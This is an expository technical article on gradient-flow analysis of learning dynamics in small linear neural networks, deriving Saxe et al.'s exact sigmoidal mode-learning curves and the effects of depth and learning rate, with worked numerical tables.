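# Gradient-flow analysis of how small neural networks learn, from Saxe et al. (2014) onward

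## Gradient descent as a differential equation, and what was known before 2014

Gradient-flow analysis is a mathematical method for working out how a neural network changes while it trains. Training normally changes the network's weights in many small steps. The method shrinks the size of these steps to zero, so that the weights follow a smooth curve and the rule for taking one step becomes a differential equation. For some small networks, that equation has an exact solution, which gives what the network has learned at any moment and therefore how long it takes to learn each part of the task. The best-known solution is in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), by the Stanford researchers Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, who presented it at a conference in 2014. It applies to networks without the nonlinear functions that give practical networks their power. Much of the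 later research is about how far its results hold for networks that have those functions, or for training with large steps.

### From steps to a flow

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights, which sit in weight matrices, one for each layer of connections. An input vector x passes through the matrices in turn, and in most networks a simple nonlinear function acts on every component between one matrix and the next. The loss E measures how far the outputs lie from the desired ones; here it is half the sum of the squared differences over the training examples. The gradient of the loss, ∇E, is the list of its slopes with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent therefore moves the weights w a little way in the opposite direction, over and over:

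w(k+1) = w(k) − η ∇E(w(k))

The number η is the learning rate, and k counts the steps. Dividing by η gives [w(k+1) − w(k)]/η = −∇E(w(k)). If we now measure time as t = ηk and let η go to zero, the left-hand side becomes a derivative:

dw/dt = −∇E(w)

This is gradient flow. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, work in the opposite direction. They start from the differential equation and apply Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for such equations, which follows the current slope in a straight line for a time η and then recomputes the slope. The result is exactly gradient descent. One unit of t contains 1/η steps, a number usually written τ. Researchers who count time in steps, as Saxe and colleagues do, write the same equation as τ dw/dt = −∇E.

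A loss with a single weight shows how close the two are. Let E = ½h(w − w*)², where w* is the best value and h the curvature. The gradient is h(w − w*), so each step multiplies the error w − w* by (1 − ηh), and after k steps the fraction (1 − ηh)^k of the starting error remains. Under gradient flow the fraction is exp(−ht). With h = 1:

| Time t | Step 0.01: steps taken | Step 0.01: error left | Step 0.5: steps taken | Step 0.5: error left | Gradient flow: error left |
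|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.3660 | 2 | 0.2500 | 0.3679 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.1340 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.1353 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.0490 | 6 | 0.0156 | 0.0498 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.0066 | 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0067 |

The small step stays within about 3 per cent of the flow throughout. The moderate step runs ahead of it, because the slope flattens on the way down and Euler's method keeps using the steeper value from the start of the step. Neither discrepancy matters much in the end, since all three columns go to zero. (Steps longer than 2/h would make the error grow.)

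Gradient descent follows the flow less closely on a hilltop. If the parabola is turned upside down, with h = −1, a weight that starts at distance 1 from the top moves away from it by a factor of exp(t) under the flow and (1 + η)^k under gradient descent. At t = 10 its distance is 22,026 under the flow, 20,959 with steps of 0.01, and only 3,325 with steps of 0.5, and the gap widens with time. Elkabetz and Cohen prove a general bound on how small η must be for gradient descent to stay within a given distance of the flow, and this bound depends on the curvature along the path. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no downward curvature anywhere), the requirement is mild, and if it is strongly convex, the requirement does not tighten with time. With downward curvature, the permitted step can in the worst case shrink exponentially with the length of training. But they also show that networks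 starting from small weights tend to follow paths with far less downward curvature than the loss has at arbitrary points. In their experiments with simple networks, reducing the step size often changed the path only slightly.

### The singular value decomposition

Most of the solutions in this field use the singular value decomposition (SVD). Any matrix M has a set of perpendicular input directions, given by unit vectors q₁, q₂, …, that it maps to perpendicular output directions, given by unit vectors p₁, p₂, …, scaling each by a factor called a singular value, with s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The SVD writes the matrix as a sum of these separate actions, M = s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + s₂p₂q₂ᵀ + ….

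The matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Its singular values are therefore 3 and 1, and M is the sum of a matrix with 1.5 in every entry and a matrix with 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it. The input and output directions are the same here. If we swap the two rows, the singular values stay the same, but (1, −1) goes to (−1, 1). The second output direction is now the reverse of the input direction, which is why the decomposition needs two sets of directions.

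The same matrix can describe a learning task. Suppose there are two training examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and desired outputs (2, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying each output by its transposed input and adding the results gives the input-output correlation matrix, which is again M. The inputs are whitened, meaning that their components are uncorrelated and equally large, so the correlation matrix contains everything about the task that a linear network can use. Each pair of input and output directions is called a mode, and its singular value s is its strength. In this task, the strong mode represents what the two examples have in common, and the weak mode represents how they differ.

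### Deep linear networks and saddle points

A deep linear network applies two or more weight matrices in sequence, with no nonlinearity between them. With L matrices, its output is W_L…W₂W₁x, and the product of the matrices is called the end-to-end matrix. The network can compute only functions that a single matrix can, and it can compute all of them if its hidden layers are wide enough. Depth still changes how the network trains, because the loss depends on a product of weights.

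A linear network with one unit in each layer and two weights, a and b, has the loss E = ½(s − ab)². When s = 1, the loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at their midpoint, (0, 0). A convex function can't be higher at a midpoint than at both ends, so the loss is not convex in the weights, even though the network's output is linear in x. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) gives a short proof for any depth. When every weight matrix is zero, changing only one of them leaves the product at zero, so the gradient there is zero. A convex function has zero gradient only at a global minimum, so the loss can't be convex unless the best possible answer to the task is to always output zero.

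The origin in the two-weight example is a saddle point. The gradient is zero there, but moving away from it decreases the loss along the line a = b, where the loss is ½(1 − a²)², and increases it along a = −b, where the loss is ½(1 + a²)². Gradient descent that starts exactly at the saddle never moves, and descent that starts nearby moves slowly at first. Each partial derivative has magnitude 0.375 at a = b = 0.5, but only about 0.01 at a = b = 0.01.

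With a third weight c, the loss ½(1 − abc)² has no curvature at the origin in any direction. The loss falls only through the product abc, which is tiny when all three weights are small. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys what is now known about such points. It distinguishes strict saddles, which have at least one direction of downward curvature, from non-strict saddles, which have none. Gradient methods almost surely avoid ending at a strict saddle. Around non-strict saddles the loss is often nearly flat, and training can slow so much that someone stops it too early. The survey also describes the minima, which are infinite in number and never isolated. In the two-weight example, they form the curve ab = 1.

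The basic theorem about this landscape is much older. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, studied linear networks with one hidden layer, often narrower than the input and output. They noted that the loss is convex in either weight matrix if the other is fixed. They also showed that, when both matrices vary, every point of zero gradient corresponds (in the whitened case) to a set of modes that the network fits perfectly while leaving out the rest. The global minimum fits the strongest modes, as many as the hidden layer has room for. Every other choice of modes gives a saddle point, so there are no poor local minima where descent could get stuck.

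For the task above, the loss at each such point is half the sum of the squared strengths of the missing modes:

| Modes fitted | Loss | With one hidden unit | With two hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | saddle | saddle |
| Weak mode only | 4.5 | saddle | saddle |
| Strong mode only | 0.5 | global minimum | saddle |
| Both | 0 | out of reach | global minimum |

The theorem assumes that the data matrices are invertible and the relevant eigenvalues are distinct. Baldi and Hornik did not consider this a real restriction, because noisy data satisfy both conditions. They also stated, without proof, that the main features carry over to networks with several hidden layers. Kawaguchi (2016) proved this for any depth and any widths in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*. Kawaguchi also found that the deeper networks have saddles without downward curvature, like the one at the origin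 in the three-weight example.

Knowing where gradient descent can stop is not enough to work out how long it spends near each of those points. Baldi and Hornik conceded that gradient descent could in theory get stuck at a saddle, but thought it unlikely based on simulations. In a companion paper, Baldi added that saddles with lower loss have fewer directions of escape and so are harder to leave. In the table, for example, a network with two hidden units can improve from the first saddle by learning either mode, but from the third only by learning the weak one. Baldi left the question of how much this mattered in practice to further simulation.

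### Solving for the motion

An exact solution for the motion itself appeared nine years after the landscape theorem. Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, took a linear network with one hidden layer and wrote training as a differential equation. With constants absorbed into the unit of time, and F standing for the linear map that fits the training data best, the equations are

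dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(F − W₂W₁),  dW₂/dt = (F − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

These are hard to solve as they stand, because the two matrices drive each other through terms of third order. But multiplying the first equation by W₁ᵀ on the right and the second by W₂ᵀ on the left gives the same expression twice, and it follows that W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ never changes during training. Fukumizu assumed that this difference is zero at the start. Weights with that property now go by the name of balanced weights. Stack W₁ᵀ on top of W₂ to make one tall matrix R, and let S be the square matrix with Fᵀ in its upper right block, F in its lower left block and zeros elsewhere. For balanced weights the product P = RRᵀ then obeys

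dP/dt = SP + PS − P²

which is a matrix Riccati equation, a relative of the equation for population growth with a ceiling. Its solution was already in the mathematical literature:

P(t) = e^(St) R₀ [I + ½R₀ᵀ(e^(St) S⁻¹ e^(St) − S⁻¹)R₀]⁻¹ R₀ᵀ e^(St)

where R₀ is R at the start. The lower left block of P is the end-to-end matrix W₂W₁, so the formula gives the whole course of learning.

Fukumizu wanted the solution to explain overtraining, the rise in a network's error on new data after a certain point in training. *Learning in neural networks and an integrable system* (Fukumizu, 1999) describes simulations in which linear networks with five inputs, three hidden units and five outputs learned from 100 noisy examples. When the true map needed all three hidden units, the error on new data showed no meaningful rise. When it needed fewer, the error fell and then rose, and the rise was stronger the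 fewer it needed. The solution explains this pattern. During an intermediate stretch of training, the part of the end-to-end matrix that fits only noise is smaller than it will be at the end, so the network is closer to the true map than it will be when training finishes.

Fukumizu's solution relies on an approximation and a balanced start. The inputs in a finite random sample are only approximately whitened, and Fukumizu left the deviation from exact whitening out of the nonlinear terms to make the equation solvable. He argued that requiring a balanced start excludes nothing of substance, since many pairs of matrices have the same product and one can always pick a balanced pair. That is true of the network's initial map, but its later path depends on which pair is chosen, and weights drawn at random will not be balanced. For this reason, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow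 Through Diagram Expansions*, call the assumption quite specific, though they credit Fukumizu with the seminal exact solution. The 2014 solution needs a different assumption, which relates the initial weights to the data.

### A different limit: very many inputs

Physicists had meanwhile derived differential equations for learning in a different way. *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) recounts that statistical physicists in the 1980s and 1990s studied learning dynamics mainly in the online setting, where the network trains on each example only once. *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) treated a nonlinear network in this setting. A "student" network with K hidden units learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network from a stream of random inputs with N components each. Only the student's first layer of weights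 changes. Saad and Solla tracked these weights only through their overlaps, which are the inner products of the student's hidden-unit weight vectors with one another and with the teacher's. With a learning rate of η/N and time measured as the number of examples divided by N, the overlaps obey ordinary differential equations that become exact as N grows.

The continuous time in these equations comes from the large number of inputs, and η can stay at any fixed size. The rate of change of the overlaps among student units therefore contains a term in η², which is absent in gradient flow, as well as terms in η. One example changes a weight vector by an amount proportional to η/N times an input whose squared length is about N, so the squared length of the change is of order η²/N. For fixed η, this is as large as the first-order effect, and it adds up to something finite over N examples. Saad and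 Solla's equations can therefore describe effects of a large learning rate, including a maximum η beyond which the student cannot reach the perfect solution.

They also described a plateau, a stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes. With three hidden units in both networks, the student quickly reached a symmetric state in which all its units had the same role, each overlapping equally with every teacher unit, and the error stayed near 0.02. This state is unstable, and tiny differences in the starting weights grew until each student unit specialised in one teacher unit, after which the error fell towards zero. Without the η² term, Saad and Solla's analysis predicted that the time on the plateau is proportional to 1/η, which matched the full equations. The plateau therefore has a fixed length in the time unit of gradient flow, and smaller steps do not remove it.

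### What remained unexplained in 2013

By 2013, researchers had fully characterized the loss of linear networks with one hidden layer, solved for their motion from balanced weights (a solution Fukumizu had applied to overtraining), and developed a theory of plateaus in one kind of nonlinear network with a single trainable layer. Saxe and colleagues opened their paper with what was still unexplained. Simulations of many kinds of network had shown long plateaus with almost no visible improvement, followed by sudden, stage-like drops in the error, but no formula connected the length of a plateau to the statistics of the training data. Researchers had also attributed the difficulty of training deep networks to local minima, nonlinear units that saturate and stop responding, and gradients that grow or shrink exponentially on their way back through the layers. A linear network has no saturating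 units and, by Baldi and Hornik's theorem, no poor local minima, so it can be used to study the difficulties that remain without those two causes. Even for these simple networks, nobody had quantified how much longer training takes with each added layer.

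## The 2014 solution for a linear network with one hidden layer

Saxe and colleagues began with the smallest network that has a hidden layer. A matrix W₁ maps the inputs to the hidden units and a matrix W₂ maps the hidden units to the outputs, with no nonlinearity. Fukumizu had already solved this network from balanced weights, but his formula is a product of matrix exponentials and an inverse, which makes it hard to tell when the network learns each part of the task. Saxe and colleagues instead looked for starting weights that let the matrix equations separate into scalar equations. They found that the network learns each mode of the task along an S-shaped curve, and that when the curve rises depends mostly on the mode's strength.

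### The two matrix equations

For a full batch of examples, gradient descent on half the summed squared error changes the weights by

ΔW₁ = η W₂ᵀ(M − W₂W₁C),  ΔW₂ = η (M − W₂W₁C)W₁ᵀ

M is the input-output correlation matrix, and C is the input correlation matrix, the sum over examples of each input times its own transpose. The bracket is the part of the input-output correlation that the network does not yet reproduce. Each weight matrix changes in proportion to this bracket and to the other weight matrix, so the updates are small when both matrices are small. The training examples enter only through M and C, so two data sets with the same M and C produce the same training run.

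If η is small, the steps turn into a flow with τ = 1/η. Saxe and colleagues also assumed whitened inputs, so that C is the identity matrix. This holds exactly when, for example, each training example switches on an input unit of its own. The equations are then

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(M − W₂W₁),  τ dW₂/dt = (M − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

which are Fukumizu's equations with M as the target map.

### Cooperation and competition

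We can now describe the weights by what they do to each mode. Mode i has an input direction qᵢ, an output direction pᵢ and a strength sᵢ. Let aᵢ = W₁qᵢ be the hidden-unit activity that qᵢ produces, and let bᵢ = W₂ᵀpᵢ be the vector of how strongly each hidden unit drives the output along pᵢ. Both vectors have one entry per hidden unit. The inner product aᵢ·bⱼ is the amount of output along pⱼ that the network produces from the input qᵢ. A network that has learned the task perfectly has aᵢ·bᵢ = sᵢ for every mode and aᵢ·bⱼ = 0 whenever i ≠ j.

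Applying the first matrix equation to qᵢ gives the motion of aᵢ. Since Mqᵢ = sᵢpᵢ, the right-hand side becomes sᵢbᵢ − W₂ᵀW₂aᵢ. The output directions are perpendicular unit vectors that span the output space, so W₂ᵀW₂ is the sum of bⱼbⱼᵀ over all j. Separating the term with j = i from the rest, and treating bᵢ in the same way, we get

τ daᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ) bᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} (aᵢ·bⱼ) bⱼ

τ dbᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ) aᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} (bᵢ·aⱼ) aⱼ

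The first term of each equation represents cooperation between the two vectors of one mode. While the mode is weaker than its target, aᵢ moves in the direction of bᵢ and bᵢ in the direction of aᵢ, so both grow and turn to point the same way. The remaining terms represent competition between modes. If the input direction of one mode produces output along the direction of another, that output is an error, and gradient descent pushes the two vectors that produce it apart until they are perpendicular.

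Competition determines which modes a narrow network learns. In the task from the previous section, with strengths 3 and 1, each a and b is a single number if the network has only one hidden unit. If that unit has learned the weak mode (a₂ = b₂ = 1) and a₁ and b₁ are tiny and equal, cooperation makes a₁ grow at the rate 3 and competition makes it shrink at the rate 1. The strong mode therefore grows at the rate 2 and takes over the hidden unit. If the unit has learned the strong mode first, the weak mode's growth rate is 1 − 3 = −2, so it decays. This is why fitting only the weak mode is a saddle point in Baldi and Hornik's landscape, while fitting only the strong one is the global minimum.

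### Starting weights that remove the competition

Competition makes the equations hard to solve in general, so Saxe and colleagues chose starting weights for which it vanishes. They assigned each mode the network must learn its own unit vector rᵢ in the space of hidden units, with all these vectors perpendicular to one another, and let aᵢ and bᵢ both point along rᵢ. Vectors that belong to different modes are then perpendicular, so every competition term is zero. The cooperation term moves aᵢ along bᵢ, which has the same direction, so the vectors change in length but never in direction. These aligned weights form an invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves after starting there. Saxe's lecture slides, *Models of representation learning dynamics*, depict the network as several one-dimensional chains, each with a single unit per layer.

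In the two-example task, the simplest aligned start gives each mode its own hidden unit. The first unit receives a small multiple of the sum of the two inputs and sends it equally to both outputs. The second receives the same multiple of their difference and sends it to the outputs with opposite signs. If all these weights have magnitude 0.0224, each mode starts with strength 0.001. Rotating the r vectors would spread each mode over both units without changing what the network computes.

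Setting up such a start requires knowing the singular value decomposition of the task before training, but Fukumizu's condition, as Yarotsky and colleagues note, does not depend on the data. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026), which uses the same reduction as a step towards a theory of nonlinear networks, also says that modes interact when training starts from arbitrary weights. In practice nobody trains from aligned weights, so the solution's value depends on how well it describes other starts.

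### Two numbers for each mode

With the directions fixed, only the lengths are left. Writing a and b for the lengths of one mode's vectors along its r, and s for its target strength, we have

τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

This is gradient flow on ½(s − ab)², the two-weight loss with a saddle at the origin from the previous section. One combination of a and b stays constant:

τ d(a² − b²)/dt = 2ab(s − ab) − 2ab(s − ab) = 0

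Each mode therefore moves along a hyperbola in the plane of a and b until it reaches the curve ab = s, where the loss is zero. Saxe and colleagues trace the conservation of a² − b² to a symmetry of the loss. Multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves the product ab, and hence the loss, unchanged. Noether's theorem from physics connects every continuous symmetry of this kind to a conserved quantity. The quantity a² − b² is also the one-mode version of the matrix difference that Fukumizu found to be constant.

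Now let u = ab, the strength of the mode in the network so far. By the product rule,

τ du/dt = a²(s − u) + b²(s − u) = (a² + b²)(s − u)

If a and b are equal at the start, they stay equal, because a² − b² remains zero. Then a² + b² = 2u, and

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Fukumizu's Riccati equation reduces to the same expression for a single mode because weights that are both aligned and equal are balanced in his sense. When the lengths are unequal, with a² − b² = c, the factor 2u becomes √(c² + 4u²). Saxe and colleagues solve this case in an appendix. Later researchers extended the solutions to more general starting weights.

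### The S-shaped curve

To solve the equation for u, put everything that contains u on one side, giving dt = τ du/[2u(s − u)], and split the fraction using 1/[u(s − u)] = (1/s)[1/u + 1/(s − u)]. Integrating from the starting strength u0 gives the time at which the mode reaches any strength u:

t = (τ/2s) ln [u(s − u0) / (u0(s − u))]

Solving this for u gives the whole course of learning:

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u0)

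This is the logistic curve, which is sigmoid (S-shaped). The table shows the two modes of the example task over time, with τ = 1 and u0 = 0.001. The loss is half the sum of the squared differences between each mode's strength and its target.

| Time t | Strong mode (s = 3) | Weak mode (s = 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 4.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 4.938 |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.007 | 3.989 |
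| 1.5 | 2.190 | 0.020 | 0.809 |
| 2 | 2.946 | 0.052 | 0.451 |
| 3 | 3.000 | 0.288 | 0.254 |
| 4 | 3.000 | 0.749 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 3.000 | 0.957 | 0.001 |

A mode reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s) ln[(s − u0)/u0]. This gives ln(2999)/6 ≈ 1.33 for the strong mode and ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45 for the weak one. While u is small, the equation is close to τ du/dt = 2su, so u grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ. The strong mode doubles every 0.12 units of time and the weak one every 0.35. Both need around ten doublings to become visible, so the strong mode becomes visible first. Because the time to half strength depends only logarithmically on the starting strength, a weak mode would need a far larger starting strength to overtake a strong one.

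Exponential growth causes both the wait and the quick rise. A mode that starts at 0.001 passes through 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008 at the same relative speed as later on, but only the last few doublings noticeably change the loss. Going from 10 per cent to 90 per cent of full strength takes τ ln(81)/2s, about 0.73 for the strong mode and 2.20 for the weak one, regardless of u0. The wait, however, gets longer as u0 gets smaller. If both modes start at 0.000001 instead, half-learning moves from 1.33 to 2.49 for the strong mode and from 3.45 to 6.91 for the weak one. The loss then stays near 0.5 for a while between the two rises, because the network has learned the strong mode and sits close to the saddle where the weak mode is still missing. With a small enough u0, the rise can be made arbitrarily short relative to the wait.

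None of this happens without a hidden layer. Each mode of a single weight matrix follows τ dw/dt = s − w, so its gap to the target shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of time. Starting from zero, each mode gets halfway at t = τ ln 2, or 0.69 here, whatever its strength. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) compares learning times with and without a hidden layer in its supplement. The time for a mode to rise from a small strength ε to within ε of its target is about τ ln(s/ε) without a hidden layer and (τ/s) ln(s/ε) with one, and the extra factor of 1/s separates the modes in time.

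### The test against random starting weights

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had already published the formula, without its derivation, in *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks* (2013). They compared it with ten simulations in which a linear network learned a set of four items from different random starts, and the curves agreed closely. The 2014 test was larger and included a nonlinear network.

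The training set had 32 orthogonal inputs, each with 1,000 output features. The features came from a five-level binary tree with the 32 inputs as its leaves. Each feature starts as a random value of +1 or −1 at the root and passes down the branches, changing sign with probability 0.1 on each one. The values at the leaves are that feature's values for the 32 inputs, so inputs on neighbouring leaves have the same value for most features. The networks had 32 hidden units and a learning rate of 0.0005, and the formula used u0 = 0.000001.

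In their 2013 work, Saxe and colleagues also give a formula for the mode strengths of such tree data when the number of features is large. The strongest mode here is what all 32 inputs have in common, the next separates the two halves of the tree, and so on down to the 16 modes that each separate a pair of neighbouring leaves. Combining the two formulas gives the following predictions, in epochs (passes through the training set, with one step each):

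| What the modes represent | Number of modes | Strength | Half-learning | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all inputs | 1 | 81 | 225 | 54 |
| First split | 1 | 56 | 319 | 79 |
| Second split | 2 | 47 | 379 | 94 |
| Third split | 4 | 38 | 464 | 117 |
| Fourth split | 8 | 29 | 599 | 153 |
| Fifth split | 16 | 19 | 883 | 232 |

With only 1,000 features, the actual strengths scatter somewhat around these values.

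Saxe and colleagues then trained two networks from small random weights, one linear and one with the S-shaped function tanh as its nonlinearity. They tracked each mode in the tanh network by measuring how much of the correlation between the network's inputs and its current outputs lay along that mode of the task. They plotted seven of the modes and described the formula as a reasonable approximation to both networks. They also measured each mode's delay, the difference between the simulated and predicted half-learning times as a fraction of the predicted one, over 100 random starts. They did not state an average, but the scale of their graph runs from −0.1 to 0.6, so the longest delays were at most about 60 per cent of the predicted time. The formula therefore predicts the order and shape of the rises much better than their exact timing.

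Saxe et al. attributed the delays to competition between modes and, in the tanh network, also to the sigmoidal nonlinearity. Modes compete because their random starting vectors are not perpendicular. When the network has learned a strong mode, the part of a weaker mode's weights that lies along the same hidden direction shrinks away, as in the example with one hidden unit, and the weaker mode has to grow from what remains. This adds little delay because learning time depends on the logarithm of the starting strength. A mode of strength 19 that loses half its starting strength is half learned only about 4 per cent later. Competition takes longer to settle between modes of similar strength, because one displaces the other at a rate equal to the difference between their strengths. Half of the modes in this task have nearly equal strengths.

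The tanh function passes small signals almost unchanged and flattens out for large ones. A tanh network with tiny weights is therefore nearly linear, and most of the wait takes place in this range, but the network leaves it later in training. At the end of training, the formula gives hidden units in the linear network a typical activity of about 0.9, where the slope of tanh is about half its value at zero. Smaller slopes mean smaller gradients and slower learning, so the agreement is a real finding about a nonlinear network.

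But this task does not require a nonlinearity, because its 32 inputs are orthogonal and a linear map can produce any outputs for them. Saxe and colleagues warned that the similarity between the two networks was probably "problem dependent". A simple counterexample is multiplying two inputs that are each +1 or −1. Over the four possible examples, the output has zero correlation with either input, so M is zero and the task has no modes. The formula therefore predicts that the network will learn nothing, although a suitable nonlinear network can learn to multiply.

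### Why small random weights come close to the formula

The formula works for random weights even though they start neither aligned nor equal. Near the origin, the product ab is negligible compared with s, and the equations for one mode become τ da/dt = sb and τ db/dt = sa. Adding and subtracting them shows that a + b grows like e^(st/τ) while a − b shrinks like e^(−st/τ). For example, with s = 1, τ = 1 and starting values a = 0.02 and b = −0.01, a reaches 0.101 and b reaches 0.100 at t = 3, when the strength of the mode is still only 0.01. The two weights therefore become nearly equal long before the loss falls noticeably. The conserved quantity a² − b² stays at 0.0003 throughout, but it becomes negligible relative to a² and b² as they grow towards 1.

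The same reasoning applies to the vectors aᵢ and bᵢ. Their sum grows and their difference shrinks, so the two vectors turn to point the same way while both are still tiny. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) named this the silent alignment effect. It requires the gradients to have stopped changing, except in overall scale, by the time the loss falls appreciably.

In 2014 the only evidence came from simulations. Yarotsky and colleagues credit Braun and colleagues with a 2022 proof for balanced starting weights. Small random weights are only approximately balanced, so the proof does not cover the 2014 simulations exactly.

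### The assumptions

The derivation rests on seven assumptions, and the simulations from small random weights drop only some of them:

| Assumption | Its use in the derivation | In the 2014 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear units | The data enter only through M and C | Dropped in the tanh network |
| Squared error | The gradient is proportional to the output error | Kept |
| Whitened inputs | C drops out, leaving only the modes of M | Kept |
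| Full batch | Every step uses the whole of M | Kept |
| Small steps | A differential equation replaces the steps | Kept |
| Aligned starting weights | The modes do not compete | Dropped |
| Equal starting weights in both layers | One equation for u replaces two for a and b | Dropped |

The simulations therefore test the starting weights and, for one task, linearity. They provide no evidence about other losses, correlated inputs, small batches or large steps.

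The full-batch equations also describe a network that updates its weights after every example, provided the learning rate is small. In the 2019 supplement, Saxe and colleagues show that the weights then barely move within an epoch, so the updates add up to the full-batch change. They require the timescale of the fastest mode, τ/s₁, to be much longer than one step, where s₁ is the largest strength. With M defined as a sum over examples, this means η must be far below 1/s₁. In the 32-input test, 1/s₁ is about 0.012, some 25 times the learning rate used. It is also the stability limit for the strongest mode once learned. For a learned mode of strength s with a = b = √s, the steepest curvature h of the loss is 2s, so the limit of 2/h on the step size is 1/s.

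The assumption of whitened inputs is harder to drop. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, show that the modes still separate for correlated inputs if the matrix C has the same input directions as M. For a mode whose input direction has variance δ, the equation becomes τ du/dt = 2u(s − δu). The early growth rate is still 2s, but the mode ends at s/δ, so with s = 3 and δ = 2 it stops at 1.5. If the directions of C and M differ, the modes stay coupled, whatever the starting weights. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) lists ten sets of exact solutions from 1998 to 2024 that rely on whitened inputs. Correlated inputs can also disturb the alignment that makes random starts behave well. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* reports experiments with ReLU units, which pass positive signals unchanged and block negative ones. Silent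 alignment occurred on whitened data, but when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, learning ran on several timescales at once, and the loss began to fall before the alignment was complete.

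## Deeper linear networks: learning time, initial weights and balanced layers

The reduction to single modes works for any number of weight matrices, and Saxe and colleagues used it to study how depth affects learning time. The effect depends mostly on the starting strength u0. With two matrices, learning time grows only with the logarithm of 1/u0, but with three or more it grows as a power of 1/u0. This difference helps to reconcile two results that seem to conflict. Saxe et al. (2014) claim that very deep linear networks need only finitely more steps than shallow ones, while Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that the number of steps can grow exponentially with depth.

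### One equation for every depth

With L weight matrices and whitened inputs, gradient flow on half the summed squared error is

τ dWₗ/dt = (W_L…Wₗ₊₁)ᵀ (M − W_L…W₁) (Wₗ₋₁…W₁)ᵀ

where an empty product stands for the identity matrix. The modes separate if the output directions of each matrix are the input directions of the next, and if the two ends of the chain match the input and output directions of M. Each mode then has one number per matrix, a₁ to a_L, and these numbers follow gradient flow on ½(s − a₁a₂…a_L)². Let u be their product. The product of all of them except aᵢ is u/aᵢ, so

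τ daᵢ/dt = (s − u) u/aᵢ

Multiplying both sides by aᵢ leaves u(s − u) on the right, which is the same for every i. Each difference aᵢ² − aⱼ² therefore stays constant, as a² − b² did with two matrices. The product rule gives

τ du/dt = (s − u) (u²/a₁² + … + u²/a_L²)

If the numbers start equal they stay equal, so each is u^(1/L) and each of the L terms in the bracket is u^(2 − 2/L). The result is the depth equation:

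τ du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u)

Setting L = 1 gives the equation for a single matrix, and L = 2 gives the logistic equation of the previous section.

While u is small, s − u is close to s, and the mode grows at a relative rate of (Ls/τ) u^(1 − 2/L). For L = 2 this rate is constant, which is why growth is exponential. For L of 3 or more the rate itself shrinks with u, so a mode that starts smaller also grows more slowly in proportion to its size. Integrating gives the approximate wait:

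t ≈ τ u0^(−(1 − 2/L)) / [(L − 2)s]

The table shows the time to half strength from the full equation, with s = 1 and τ = 1.

| Weight matrices L | u0 = 0.001 | u0 = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.45 | 6.91 |
| 3 | 9.14 | 99.1 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 500 |
| 8 | 29.7 | 5,271 |
| 100 | 8.93 | 7,741 |

Making a mode's initial strength a thousand times smaller doubles the wait before it rises in a network with two matrices, multiplies the wait by about 11 with three, and by almost 870 with a hundred. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent of full strength hardly changes, taking 2.2 units of time with two matrices and 2.0 with three, so plateaus stand out more in deeper networks. Strong modes are still learned first, because the wait is proportional to 1/s.

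### Putting the learning rate back in

In the column for u0 = 0.001, the network with 100 matrices learns faster than the one with four. This happens because the depth equation approaches τ du/dt = L u²(s − u) as L grows, and the factor L speeds up learning. In continuous time, learning time therefore goes to zero as depth goes to infinity. Saxe and colleagues pointed out that this depends on the steps being infinitely small. A real run takes finite steps, and the largest stable step shrinks with depth.

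In a learned mode whose L numbers all equal s^(1/L), a small change in any one number changes the product by s^(1 − 1/L) times as much. If all L change together, the effects add up, and the steepest curvature of the loss is L s^(2 − 2/L). The stability limit on the learning rate is 2 divided by this curvature, or 2/L for s = 1. The best rate therefore falls like 1/L, which cancels the factor L in the depth equation.

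Suppose that each network uses a learning rate of 0.1/L, a twentieth of the stability limit. The number of steps to half strength, again with s = 1, is then:

| Weight matrices L | Steps, u0 = 0.001 | Steps, u0 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 22 |
| 3 | 274 | 36 |
| 4 | 621 | 46 |
| 8 | 2,380 | 68 |
| 100 | 8,932 | 99 |
| Limit of infinite depth | 10,049 | 102 |

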